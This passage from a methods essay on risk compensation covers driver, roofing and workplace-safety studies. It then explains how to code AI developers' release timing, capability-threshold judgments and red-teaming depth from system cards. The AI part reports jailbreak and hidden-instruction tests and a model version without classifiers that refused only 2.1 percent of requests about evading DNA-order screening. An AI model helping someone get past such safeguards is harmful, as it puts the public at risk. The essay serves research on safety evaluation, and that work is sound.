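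Earlier crash data suggested that ABS caused run-off-road crashes, but data that NHTSA published in 2000 suggested that it helped prevent them. This change is a hint of misuse rather than compensation, because misuse should fade as drivers get used to the brakes, whereas compensation should grow as they learn to trust them. Improvements to the brakes could also explain the change.

### What accident data leave out

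Maheshri and Winston, two of the three researchers behind the Washington study, have since argued that most research on car safety cannot identify the effects that researchers claim to measure (*Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, May 2026).

They mainly criticize research that uses only police accident reports, because those reports omit the accidents that a device prevented or that careful driving avoided. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 drivers crash in a year and 10 of them are badly hurt. With a new device they drive more aggressively, so 150 crash and 10 are badly hurt. The number of serious injuries is unchanged, but the share of crashes with a serious injury falls from 10 percent to 6.7 percent, so in the accident reports the device appears to have cut the danger by a third. A device that mainly prevented minor crashes could look harmful, because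 a larger share of the remaining crashes would be serious.

Maheshri and Winston also reject crash tests and closed-course experiments as a guide to real driving, because without real danger or other consequences, drivers don't face the trade-off between safety and speed that produces compensation. Maheshri and Winston have more confidence in aggregate studies, such as the seat belt panels, which cover every driver in a state. However, these studies need a law or some other event that changes protection in some places and not others, and researchers can rarely tell from them which drivers responded.

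The objection to accident-only data applies to some of the evidence on ABS. Evans compared the types of crashes that cars with and without ABS had in five American states. He found, for example, that cars with ABS had a 39 percent higher risk of rollover relative to other crashes. This could mean that they had more rollovers or fewer crashes of other kinds, and he acknowledged that his method cannot distinguish between the two.

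This objection doesn't apply to the Washington study, which included drivers who had no accidents. But Maheshri and Winston now argue that studies of individual drivers almost never have a credible instrument, because a driver's temperament affects nearly everything a researcher might use as one. That criticism applies to the Washington study, which relied partly on whether people had owned a car with the same device before, because cautious people are more likely to have done so. Maheshri and Winston still cite the study's result as an example of compensation, without applying their criticism to it.

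The critique applies much less to the Munich experiment. The drivers were at work, carrying passengers on public roads where the danger was real, and they were randomly assigned their brakes. The Ohio overpass study did not depend on accidents either, although its drivers had chosen their own cars. For the 12 commuters, the relevant objection is that people may drive more carefully when they know someone is recording them. Hiding the study's purpose doesn't remove that effect, but makes it less likely to have differed between the two months.

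Maheshri and Winston also point out that speeding tickets, which Vertlib and colleagues used, miss most speeding. This biases the comparison between drivers with and without warning systems only if one group is easier to catch. If police catch 1 percent of the speeding drivers in each group, the ratio between the groups will still be right.

Their own comparison of methods also has a weakness. They note that crash tests and accident reports suggest seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent, compared with about 10 percent in aggregate studies, and they attribute the gap mostly to bias. They acknowledge that the studies estimate different things, but this explains more of the gap than they allow, because a belt law does not make everyone wear a belt. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45 percent and a law raises belt use from 40 to 62 percent, deaths should fall by only about 12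 percent even if drivers do not compensate by taking more risks.

Maheshri and Winston suggest using sensors on roads and in vehicles to record driving all the time, whether or not anyone crashes. The Ohio study did this on a small scale with a laser gun. Maheshri and Winston also describe a newer aggregate study they did with Yidi Wu, of driver-assistance systems that manufacturers added at different times to different versions of the same car. The systems reduced accidents by 11 to 14 percent. This could be true even if the Israeli drivers did speed more because of their warning systems, since speeding could offset only part of the benefit. But like the Washington figure, this one is a net effect, so it doesn't show how much drivers compensated.

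## Workplace safety: protected workers, inspected employers and injury reports

Drivers and hockey players choose most of their own risks and are among the first to get hurt. In a factory, the employer decides how fast the line runs and whether the machines have guards, but it is the workers who get injured. The employer also writes most of the injury records, so if recorded injuries fall after a safety measure, researchers have to find out whether fewer people got hurt or the employer recorded fewer injuries.

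### Shingles on a virtual roof

Workers, like drivers, can change their behavior in response to protection. In *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, the engineers Jesus de la Garza and Sogand Hasanzadeh and the psychologist E. Scott Geller describe an experiment they published in 2020. Participants installed asphalt shingles on a real roof section with a 27-degree slope, while projections around them made it seem that they were 20 feet above the ground.

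Hasanzadeh's dissertation, *Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies* (Mohammadhasanzadeh 2020), lists the three levels of protection: none, a fall-arrest system (a harness and rope that catch a falling worker), and that system plus a guardrail. Each participant worked under all three in random order, so that the guardrail would not always come last, after participants had got used to the height.

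Sensors on the participants' heads and ankles tracked their movements. With more protection, they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent more time where they could fall. Their risk-taking rose by as much as 55 percent, and they had more near misses. Their behavior changed most with the guardrail.

The 55 percent increase is the largest the researchers found, and it measures exposure to a fall, not the number of falls. A guardrail can make people much safer even if they spend longer beside it. Suppose it prevents 90 percent of falls per hour at the edge, and workers then spend 55 percent more time there. For every 100 falls without the rail, there would be 10 with it if they worked as before, and 15.5 once they had changed their behavior. The offset ratio is 5.5 / 90, or about 0.06. The researchers write of a "false sense of security", but working nearer the edge may be reasonable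 behind a rail. We would have to know how far the participants overestimated their equipment to call the feeling false.

The participants were students standing in for unskilled roofers, although the researchers' popular account calls them construction workers. The effect among real roofers could be smaller, because a roofer who has seen a colleague fall may trust a harness less than a student does, or larger, because a roofer who earns more by finishing early has a better reason to hurry. The drop was also virtual, so the study is open to Maheshri and Winston's objection to experiments without real danger. But the participants were less stressed when they had protection, so the height probably did worry them a little.

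*Effect of Time Pressure and Cognitive Demand on Line Workers' Risk-Taking Behaviors* (Pooladvand, Kiper and colleagues, 2022) used a similar set-up for electrical-line work and added time pressure and mental load. The subjects were actual line workers standing in a utility bucket, according to Purdue University's *Improving Worker Safety*. Under pressure, they took more risks without perceiving the job as more dangerous, and they relied too much on their safety technology.

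Pooladvand and colleagues interpret this as risk compensation. However, people in a hurry may cut corners whether or not they have protective equipment. To show that time pressure strengthens compensation, an experiment needs four conditions: with and without protection, each with and without time pressure. If protection increased the time spent at the edge by 10 minutes for relaxed workers and 25 minutes for hurried ones, time pressure would have increased compensation by 15 minutes.

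Protection can also make people more careful in other ways. One of the three roofing researchers had earlier compared pizza-delivery drivers at two stores. Drivers at one store helped set a goal of stopping completely at 80 percent of intersections, while managers at the other imposed the same goal. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. De la Garza and colleagues think this happened because those drivers had a choice, but with only one store of each kind, any other difference between the stores could explain the result.

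### Inspections by lottery

Safety inspectors tend to visit workplaces after trouble such as an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore often have more injuries than uninspected ones, and a simple comparison would suggest that inspections cause injuries. A before-and-after comparison errs in the other direction, because injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes. An inspection that follows a bad year will therefore look effective even if it did nothing.

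Random inspections by California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, make it possible to avoid both problems. Between 1996 and 2006, the agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, so the chosen workplaces should, on average, have had the same hazards and the same recent luck as the others.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected firms with 409 others, each in the same industry and part of California as an inspected firm and as close as possible to it in number of employees. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that an inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 percent (with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 18 percent) and the cost of injuries by 26 percent (from 8 to 51 percent). If both estimates are right, the average injury also became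 about 18 percent cheaper, so inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular, but both intervals are wide. They found no sign that inspections reduced firms' sales or employment, and slightly fewer of the inspected firms had closed by 2006.

The comparison group is weaker than the word "lottery" suggests. In its review of the study, the US Department of Labor noted that the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they had to pick similar firms from all those that Cal/OSHA had not inspected. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited, so the comparison group may include firms that the lottery chose but an inspector skipped. The Department rated the causal evidence as "moderate" for this reason. However, the two groups had similar injury levels and trends before the inspections, which supports the comparison.

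A federal program avoids this weakness because its lottery list survives. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarizes the results for 13,251 hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. In the researchers' pre-specified analysis, being chosen for inspection led to 3 percent fewer injuries that kept people off work over about four years, with a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard for significance. Only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces were inspected, so the effect per inspection was about 3 / 0.8, or 4 percent. Inspectors also visited 24 percent of the workplaces not chosen, within three years. Dividing the 3 percent instead by the gap between the groups, 0.8 − 0.24, gives about 5 percent, but this estimate is rough because the two groups' inspections came at different times.

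In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the same three researchers estimate that a federal inspection led to 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years. The analysis they planned in advance is the stricter test because it left them less freedom to choose a method after seeing the data. Inspections probably prevent some injuries, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

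None of this gives an offset ratio. A guardrail stops some falls even if everyone works as before, but an inspection protects nobody until the employer acts on it, so there is no expected reduction "with conduct unchanged" to compare with the actual one. An employer could still compensate, for example by fixing the machine the inspector criticized and neglecting the ones the inspector didn't look at. Total injuries would include the harm from that neglect but would not show it separately.

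Voluntary safety programs are harder to evaluate than lotteries. Levine's testimony to Congress on the California study (2012) gives the example of a federal program that admits only workplaces with injury rates below their industry's average. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the program's methods and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members' injury rates will be low and will have fallen since they adopted the methods, so the methods will appear to work.

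### When the records change

The California study counted workers' compensation claims (requests for insurance payments after an injury) because inspections can change how employers keep their own injury logs. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order the employer to improve them. A plant might have 20 injuries and record 12 in the year before an inspection, then have 18 and record 16 in the year after. Its actual injuries would have fallen by 10 percent, but its recorded injuries would have risen by a third. According to Levine, after the federal agency OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor recordkeeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled.

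The error can go the other way if plants can avoid inspection by reporting few injuries. In late 1981, federal inspectors and those of several states began to check plants' injury records on site before deciding which plants to inspect. Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, compared changes in reported injuries across states and industries with and without this procedure. Among 3,059 uninspected plants, reported injury rates fell by 5 to 14 percent where the procedure could apply. A plant could have lowered its reported rate, and so avoided inspection, either by preventing injuries or by leaving them out of its records.

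Claims miss many injuries too. The American Prospect's *How America Let Its Workers Compensation System Fail* (2026) reports on 114 cases of workers whose jobs had made them sick, more than 90 percent of whom received nothing from the system. Claims can still show the percentage change in injuries if the safety measure does not change the share of injuries that people claim for. For example, if half of all injuries lead to a claim both before and after an inspection, a 10 percent fall in injuries produces a 10 percent fall in claims. Levine argues that claims are suitable because an inspection does not change anyone's incentives to record them.

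### Why claims rise with benefits

Almost every American state requires employers to carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays injured workers' medical bills and part of their lost wages, whoever was at fault. Because workers lose less money when they are injured, they may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. The insurance pays after an accident rather than preventing it as a guardrail would, but moral hazard is similar enough to risk compensation to raise the same measurement problems.

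Suppose a state raises its workers' compensation benefits and claims go up by 4 percent. Workers may have become less careful, so that more of them got hurt. Or they may have been just as careful but claimed for injuries they would previously have ignored, or for injuries that never happened. The 4 percent also reflects anything employers did to reduce claims. Many employers pay premiums that depend on their past claims (experience rating), so higher benefits give them more reason to install machine guards. They save just as much if they press injured workers not to claim.

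*Workers' Compensation* (Hunt and Dillender, 2017) reviews three decades of research on these effects. Comparing small firms with large ones helps isolate the employers' response, because large firms' premiums depend more on their own claims. In a study of manufacturers, a 10 percent rise in benefits increased reported injuries by 3.8 to 7.7 percent at workplaces with fewer than 100 employees, but by only 1.8 percent at those with more than 500. Large employers evidently held injury reports down, though not necessarily by making work safer.

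If higher benefits mainly affect what workers report, claims should rise most for injuries that are hard to verify, such as a sore back, and less for those a doctor can easily confirm, such as a broken arm. Hunt and Dillender describe two studies that found this pattern, one of them among construction workers in Quebec. Comparing types of injury can also help explain how employers respond. When Ontario tied premiums more closely to claims in 2004, reported injuries fell, especially those that were easy to dispute, which suggests that firms were contesting claims more than they were preventing injuries.

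### Counting deaths

Researchers can avoid most of the reporting problem by counting deaths, which workers can't fake and employers would struggle to hide. *Workers' Compensation and the Distribution of Occupational Injuries* (Ruser, 1993) studied 2,798 manufacturing workplaces and found that higher benefits were associated with more nonfatal injuries of most kinds but fewer deaths. *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (Moore and Viscusi, 1989) estimated that death rates would be more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation. If so, employers' safety efforts outweighed any carelessness among workers, and much of the rise in nonfatal injuries probably came from increased reporting.

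That inference assumes that deaths and minor injuries respond to benefits in the same way. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, give two reasons to doubt this. A death costs the employer far more than a sprain, so the employer may concentrate on preventing deaths. Workers may also take less care to avoid sprains but stay just as careful around deadly hazards, because no benefit makes up for dying. In that case, a rise in sprains and a fall in deaths could both be real.

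Deaths can also rise. When states introduced workers' compensation in the early twentieth century, the new laws were associated with a 28 percent increase in the death rate in coal mining, after adjusting for other mining laws, coal prices and machinery. Mines paid many of their workers by the ton, so a miner working alone in a distant part of the mine could earn more by finishing loading a car before propping up the roof. The new insurance made that risk less costly for the miner's family, and a supervisor could not visit often enough to prevent it. Fishback and Kantor report that deaths from machinery fell when states introduced the laws, although a reanalysis found a smaller effect that could have been chance. Manufacturers could prevent many machinery accidents by putting guards near the blades, and a factory foreman could probably meet with 60 workers in two hours, which took a whole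 day in a mine.

This explanation fits the facts, but Fishback and Kantor inferred it from the difference between industries and did not observe miners becoming less careful. They also could not completely rule out better reporting of deaths as a cause.

More recent data show much less moral hazard, or none. Huet-Vaughn and Benzarti (2020), in *Modern US Workers' Compensation and Work-Related Injury*, studied two decades of state reforms, most of which made the insurance less generous. They analyzed fatal and nonfatal injuries separately and checked whether injury trends in reforming and other states had been parallel before the reforms. They set aside 9 of their 48 analyses because the trends may not have been parallel. They found no consistent effect of the reforms on either kind of injury and could generally rule out changes of more than about 10 percent. They criticize an earlier study,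 which linked higher benefits to fewer deaths, for not showing that its trends were parallel.

The coal result and the modern ones could both be right. The early laws created a large new benefit where families had often received nothing, while recent reforms mostly adjusted an existing one. Also, few people today work unsupervised and are paid by the ton, as many coal miners were.

### Conditions for each design

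In a simulation, the researcher must be able to add and remove the protection while keeping everything else the same, and participants must feel enough danger for it to affect their behavior. The researcher also needs a way to estimate harm from the behavior measured. For example, the time participants spend near a roof edge is useful only if the researcher knows how often people fall from there with and without a rail.

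For a lottery, the agency must keep the full list of workplaces in the draw, and researchers must compare every workplace chosen, including those inspectors skipped, with every workplace not chosen. Uninspected workplaces must not react to their neighbors' inspections, because if they improve safety in case they are next, the comparison will understate the effect of inspections. The lottery must also include many workplaces, since even 13,251 were not quite enough to distinguish a 3 percent change from chance.

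Studies that rely on reports need at least one outcome that would be recorded the same way with or without the safety measure. Deaths from sudden accidents come closest. Deaths from diseases that develop slowly don't qualify, because years can pass before anyone connects them with the job. But sudden deaths are too rare for many studies. The United States had 4,585 deaths at work in 2013, an average of about 92 per state, which is too few to distinguish a 10 percent change in one state from chance.

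## Recording release timing, capability thresholds and red-teaming depth

Researchers have studied risk compensation by measuring Ohio drivers' speeds with a laser gun and counting hockey players' penalty minutes. No comparable record exists for AI developers, so researchers have to build one from system cards, safety frameworks and outside testers' reports. The method, which social scientists call coding, is to write a rule that turns each document into a number or a category. The rule has to be clear enough that two people applying it separately will usually get the same answer.

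These variables measure developers' conduct rather than harm, so a researcher who found that a developer had cut a week of testing would still have to estimate how much danger that added.

### From the first testable version to release

A good measure of haste is the number of days between a model's first testable version and its release. Developers may not publish the earlier date, so the coder should use the earliest documented date on which a testable version existed and record the interval as a minimum. In a summary included in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) dates its observations of an early snapshot to September 23. Anthropic released the model on November 9, so the interval was at least 47 days.

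A minimum like this can change even if the developer's pace does not. If Anthropic keeps the same training and release schedule next time but gives METR a snapshot two weeks earlier, the interval will look two weeks longer.

To record how much time outside testers had, the coder needs the dates when they got access, received something close to the final product, and reported. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives all three for OpenAI's model. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, got access on October 26, received the launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. Its testers had 18 days in all, but only seven with the launch candidates. OpenAI released the model four days after the final report, though it had received preliminary findings on October 30.

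The coder should record the length of an evaluator's access separately from the number of tasks it ran, because access time doesn't measure how much testing was done. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1 and the same with Claude Opus 5.5, on which it ran five tasks. The coder should convert both figures to calendar days (about 14) before comparing them with SecureBio's.

Staged releases need a separate date for each group of users, because a single date would be misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for an earlier model, describes a rollout that started with a limited set of organizations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days. For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI planned to admit only a small group of testers at first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company again split one model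 into Fable 5.2, for everyone, and Mythos 5.2, for organizations that apply for access. Google also keeps its most cyber-capable configuration out of general release, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

A developer can also give users more access after launch. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The coder should record this as a separate, dated event, because later documents are hard to interpret without it. For example, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it wrote that it was using the same biological safeguards it had deployed with Fable 5, which could mean the original version or the looser one.

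Delays are the most interesting timing data for a study of compensation, and the hardest to code. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release over "several weeks" while it strengthened the safeguards. Without the originally planned date, a coder can record that a delay occurred but not how long it was.

### Why the gap between releases is a poor measure

The number of days between releases is much easier to find, but it reveals little about risk. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Opus 5.5 on September 22. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as the company's first release since it called for "pacing the frontier". A 21-day gap seems inconsistent with slowing down.

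But Opus 5.5 belonged to a different product line and performed about as well as Fable 5.1 on most work. Anthropic found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 in its tests for chemical and biological risks. The release probably added less danger than a much more capable model released after six months would have.

The next gap, 48 days, is no better as evidence of caution. METR was already recording its observations of an early Mythos 5.2 the day after Opus 5.5 came out. A company developing several models in parallel can release one every few weeks and still test each for months.

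The gap also depends on how a company divides its progress into releases. If it releases three small upgrades instead of one large one, the gaps shrink, but the company and its users get two extra chances to discover a problem before the model reaches its full strength. A researcher who used the gap to measure risk would count the three smaller releases as more reckless.

### Judging whether a model has reached a threshold

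For capability thresholds, a study needs to record the developer's judgment of each model and any change in the threshold. The judgment is usually in the part of the system card that covers the safety framework. The coder should choose between "reached", "treated as reached", "not reached" and "inconclusive", and copy the developer's reasons. "Treated as reached" is for developers that apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution. "Inconclusive" is for results like one Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1. A version without safeguards scored within the range for a threshold on harmful manipulation, but Anthropic doubted the test was still informative because it seemed too easy for current models and used simulated targets instead of people.

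Anthropic's judgments about biological weapons show why the reasons for a threshold decision matter. The company has a lower threshold for these weapons, CB-1, and a higher one for new weapons, CB-2. It treated Opus 5.5 as past CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic reached the same judgment about Mythos 5.2, but with stronger evidence of danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's results from an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without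 the model. However, no submission had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new.

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but objected that nobody knew what result would have changed it. This is the main weakness of the variable. Anthropic had already placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds in July, and it did the same with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. A yes-or-no variable would show no change over those months, although the estimated working time that the model replaced rose by nearly 80 percent between the last two. A developer's records might look like this if it were gradually becoming more tolerant of risk and giving the same answer to stronger and stronger evidence, but they would also look like this if the danger were still below the threshold. The coder should therefore record the test results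 as well as the verdict.

An outside estimate can partly check a developer's judgment about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of development. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in early November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold. A coder should enter the company's judgment and the outside estimate in separate columns, and doesn't have to settle the dispute.

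OpenAI's judgments have varied more. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below High. It also reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity.

### Coding a change in the framework

When a developer revises its safety framework, the coder should compare which models the old and new wording would cover. The coder records the threshold as "raised" if the new wording covers fewer models and no new ones, "lowered" if it covers all the same models and more, and "redefined" if each wording covers some models that the other doesn't. The remaining codes are "added" and "dropped". A raised threshold protects people less, even though it sounds stricter, because a model can become more dangerous before the stronger safeguards apply.

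Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy raised the CB-2 threshold. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, an earlier post on Mowshowitz's blog, the threshold used to cover models that could significantly help people develop new weapons, and now covers only those that could functionally replace scarce human experts. A model that sped up a skilled team's work without replacing its rarest specialist would meet the old wording but not the new. Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in a system card, so a coder relying on the company's label could record it as either.

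The change also affects how to read later judgments. Under the old wording, Mythos 5.2 might have counted as past CB-2, since most participants could not have done the work in time without it. The low feasibility scores suggest otherwise, so two careful coders could disagree. A study should ask coders to apply both versions of the threshold to every model, so that a change in the threshold is not mistaken for a safer model.

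Developers announce some of these changes themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on changes since the previous report, including updated thresholds for new weapons and for automating AI research.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also revised their frameworks, moving in opposite directions on similar dangers. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework. A model's ability to persuade no longer triggers requirements under that framework, though other company policies still restrict persuasion. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework.

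A developer can also weaken a framework without moving a threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card. The coding sheet therefore needs a field for changes in what a threshold requires and how much weight it is given.

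Raising a capability threshold is risk compensation only if better safeguards prompted it. A developer might instead raise one because a rival has made progress or because evidence shows that harmless models crossed the old one. The coder should record any reason the developer gives, without assuming it is the whole reason.

### What to record about red-teaming

A study should record the number of red-team testers, the hours they worked and the number of outside organizations involved as separate measures of red-teaming depth. Combining them into one score would require weights that nobody has a basis for choosing.

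Human effort is the simplest part of red-teaming depth to record. In the exercise with Mythos 5.2, 32 participants had 16 hours each, for a maximum of 512 person-hours. But they were testing how much the model could help them, which is different from trying to break through its safeguards. The coder should count these two kinds of hours separately and note the testers' qualifications. The coder should also count automated attacks, because a developer can use them in place of human testing. OpenAI uses an AI attacker called GPT-Red, so its human hours could fall while the number of attacks rises.

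The coder should also record which versions of the model the testers could use, especially any without safeguards. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one without any biological safeguards and one with only the classifiers switched off. The version without classifiers should still have refused dangerous requests because of its training, as earlier models had, but it refused only 2.1 percent of requests in a test about evading the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

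This is a clear example of a finding fixed before release. All versions with the full safeguards refused every request, so the flaw would have mattered mainly if someone had got past the classifiers or had permission to use the model without them. A count of such fixes is hard to interpret without the other variables, because a developer with no fixes to report may have built a very safe model or hardly tested it.

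The coder should record how independent outside testers were as well as who they were. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with unusually good access, including to a version without safeguards and to the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of Anthropic's models, although METR wrote the first drafts and approved the final text.

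The table compares some of the testing details disclosed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | With Gray Swan, on resistance to malicious instructions hidden in content | By METR, for 10 business days | By METR, for 10 business days, with five tasks |
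| Weaker safeguards | Jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards | Outside testers could get versions without harmlessness training | A "helpful-only" version in a test of influence campaigns |
| Results of attacks | Resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in OpenAI's own tests | No critical jailbreak found for Fable 5.1 | No critical jailbreak found |

These entries don't show which model had the deepest testing. A percentage of attacks resisted and a statement that nobody found a critical jailbreak have no common unit, and each depends on how hard the attackers tried. Some of OpenAI's jailbreak tests use a better format, reporting the worst result for a given number of attempts. A coder can then at least compare two models that faced the same attackers for the same number of attempts.

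The same amount of testing can become shallower as models improve. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Those tasks might have been enough to do so for a weaker model. A study that counted only tasks or hours would record no change, even though the testers had learned less about what the model could do.

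### Why incidents and benchmark scores are weak substitutes

Counting harmful incidents, as traffic researchers count deaths, would be simpler, but most of the counting depends on the developer, as it did with employers' injury logs. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes a case that became public because Anthropic disclosed it. A company with poor monitoring might have had similar users and nothing to report.

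Better monitoring can also raise the number of reported incidents even when attempts at misuse are falling, just as more complete injury records can hide a fall in injuries. No one has a complete list of people who misuse AI, so the reports can't be checked against one.

The worst incidents would be harder to hide, but they are too rare to use as a measure of risk-taking. A developer with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. A developer with a 5 percent chance each year still has about a 60 percent chance, so both would probably have no catastrophes on record, even though one took five times the risk.

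Safety benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks, are plentiful but have a different flaw, in that many of them correlate highly with general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, calculated a general ability score for a group of chat models from 12 standard tests and compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. For MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 78.7 percent, higher than the 67.5 percent average correlation among the ability tests themselves.

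A correlation between safety benchmark scores and capability is worse than ordinary measurement error for a study of risk compensation, because it can make compensation look like an improvement in safety. If a developer responded to better safeguards by releasing a more capable model, the model's score would tend to rise. Ren and colleagues studied models that are now old, and not every safety benchmark had this problem, so a researcher would have to check the correlation for each benchmark using current models.

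Comparisons over time have further problems. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI used prompts that AI attackers had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models did badly on them, so the test exaggerates how much the new model has improved. OpenAI also retired two older tests because recent models did too well on them, and warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones.

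A score recorded at launch can also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models with 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Most models' results were stable over the month to early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to about 57 percent.

### A coding sheet for GPT-6.2 Astra

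OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and SecureBio's report provide most of what a coder needs for a short sheet.

| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | November 17, 2026 | OpenAI, SecureBio |
| First testable version to release | At least 22 days | SecureBio |
| Outside testing | 18 days, including 7 with launch candidates | SecureBio |
| Threshold judgments | Cybersecurity: Critical. Biology and chemistry: High. AI self-improvement: High | EconoTimes |
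| Outside bodies | At least one | SecureBio |
| Outside access without safeguards | Yes, for biology | SecureBio |
| Finding fixed before release | Yes: refusals with classifiers off rose from 2.1% to 100% | SecureBio |
| Hours of expert testing | Not yet searched | To check: system card and SecureBio's full technical report |

For the final dataset, the coder should replace the news report with the system card's wording on thresholds. Every entry should link to a saved copy of its source, because developers edit these documents. On June 25, 2026, about two weeks after releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic changed the alignment risk in its system card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Coders who read the summary before and after the change could have recorded different risk levels without either making a mistake.

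Two people should fill in each sheet independently. Ideally, they would not know which safety measure the study is about, so they can't unconsciously code the documents to fit the theory. Hiding the developer's name in a system card is nearly impossible, but the researcher can at least give the coders the documents in random order.

The researcher then needs to measure how often the two coders agree beyond chance. Suppose they classify 50 framework changes as "raised" or "not raised" and agree on 40, or 80 percent. If each coder chooses "raised" 70 percent of the time, they would agree on 58 percent by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance: (80 − 58) / (100 − 58), or 0.52. That would be mediocre, and a good reason to rewrite the rule before coding anything else.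 A third person can settle the remaining disagreements, but the study should report the kappa calculated before they are settled.

The rule for missing information is the one most likely to affect the results. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI developers are often so opaque that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to verify their safety claims. Coders will therefore find many gaps. They should enter "done" only if a document states that the developer or tester did something, and "not done" only if a document states that they did not. For instance, METR wrote that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Coders should therefore enter "not done" for METR, but Anthropic or other testers may have done so. If an agreed list of documents contains no statement either way, the entry is "not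 disclosed". "Not yet searched" is a temporary entry that coders should replace before the analysis.

Researchers should never record "not disclosed" as zero. Suppose outside testers got a version without safeguards in 4 of 10 releases and did not in 2, and the developers disclosed nothing about the other 4. The true share is somewhere between 40 and 80 percent, and the researcher should run the analysis at both extremes. If the estimated effect of a safety measure changes sign between them, the researcher cannot tell from the data whether the measure led developers to test more or less. Guessing the missing values to narrow the range would be especially risky if the safety measure also changed how much developers disclose.

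## Confounders that would mislead a study of AI developers

Coders could fill in every coding sheet correctly and still not know why a developer changed its conduct. Suppose a developer strengthens its classifiers in March and releases a much more dangerous model in April. The stronger classifiers may have reassured its managers enough to release the model. Or the managers may have known since January how dangerous the model would be and ordered the stronger classifiers for that reason.

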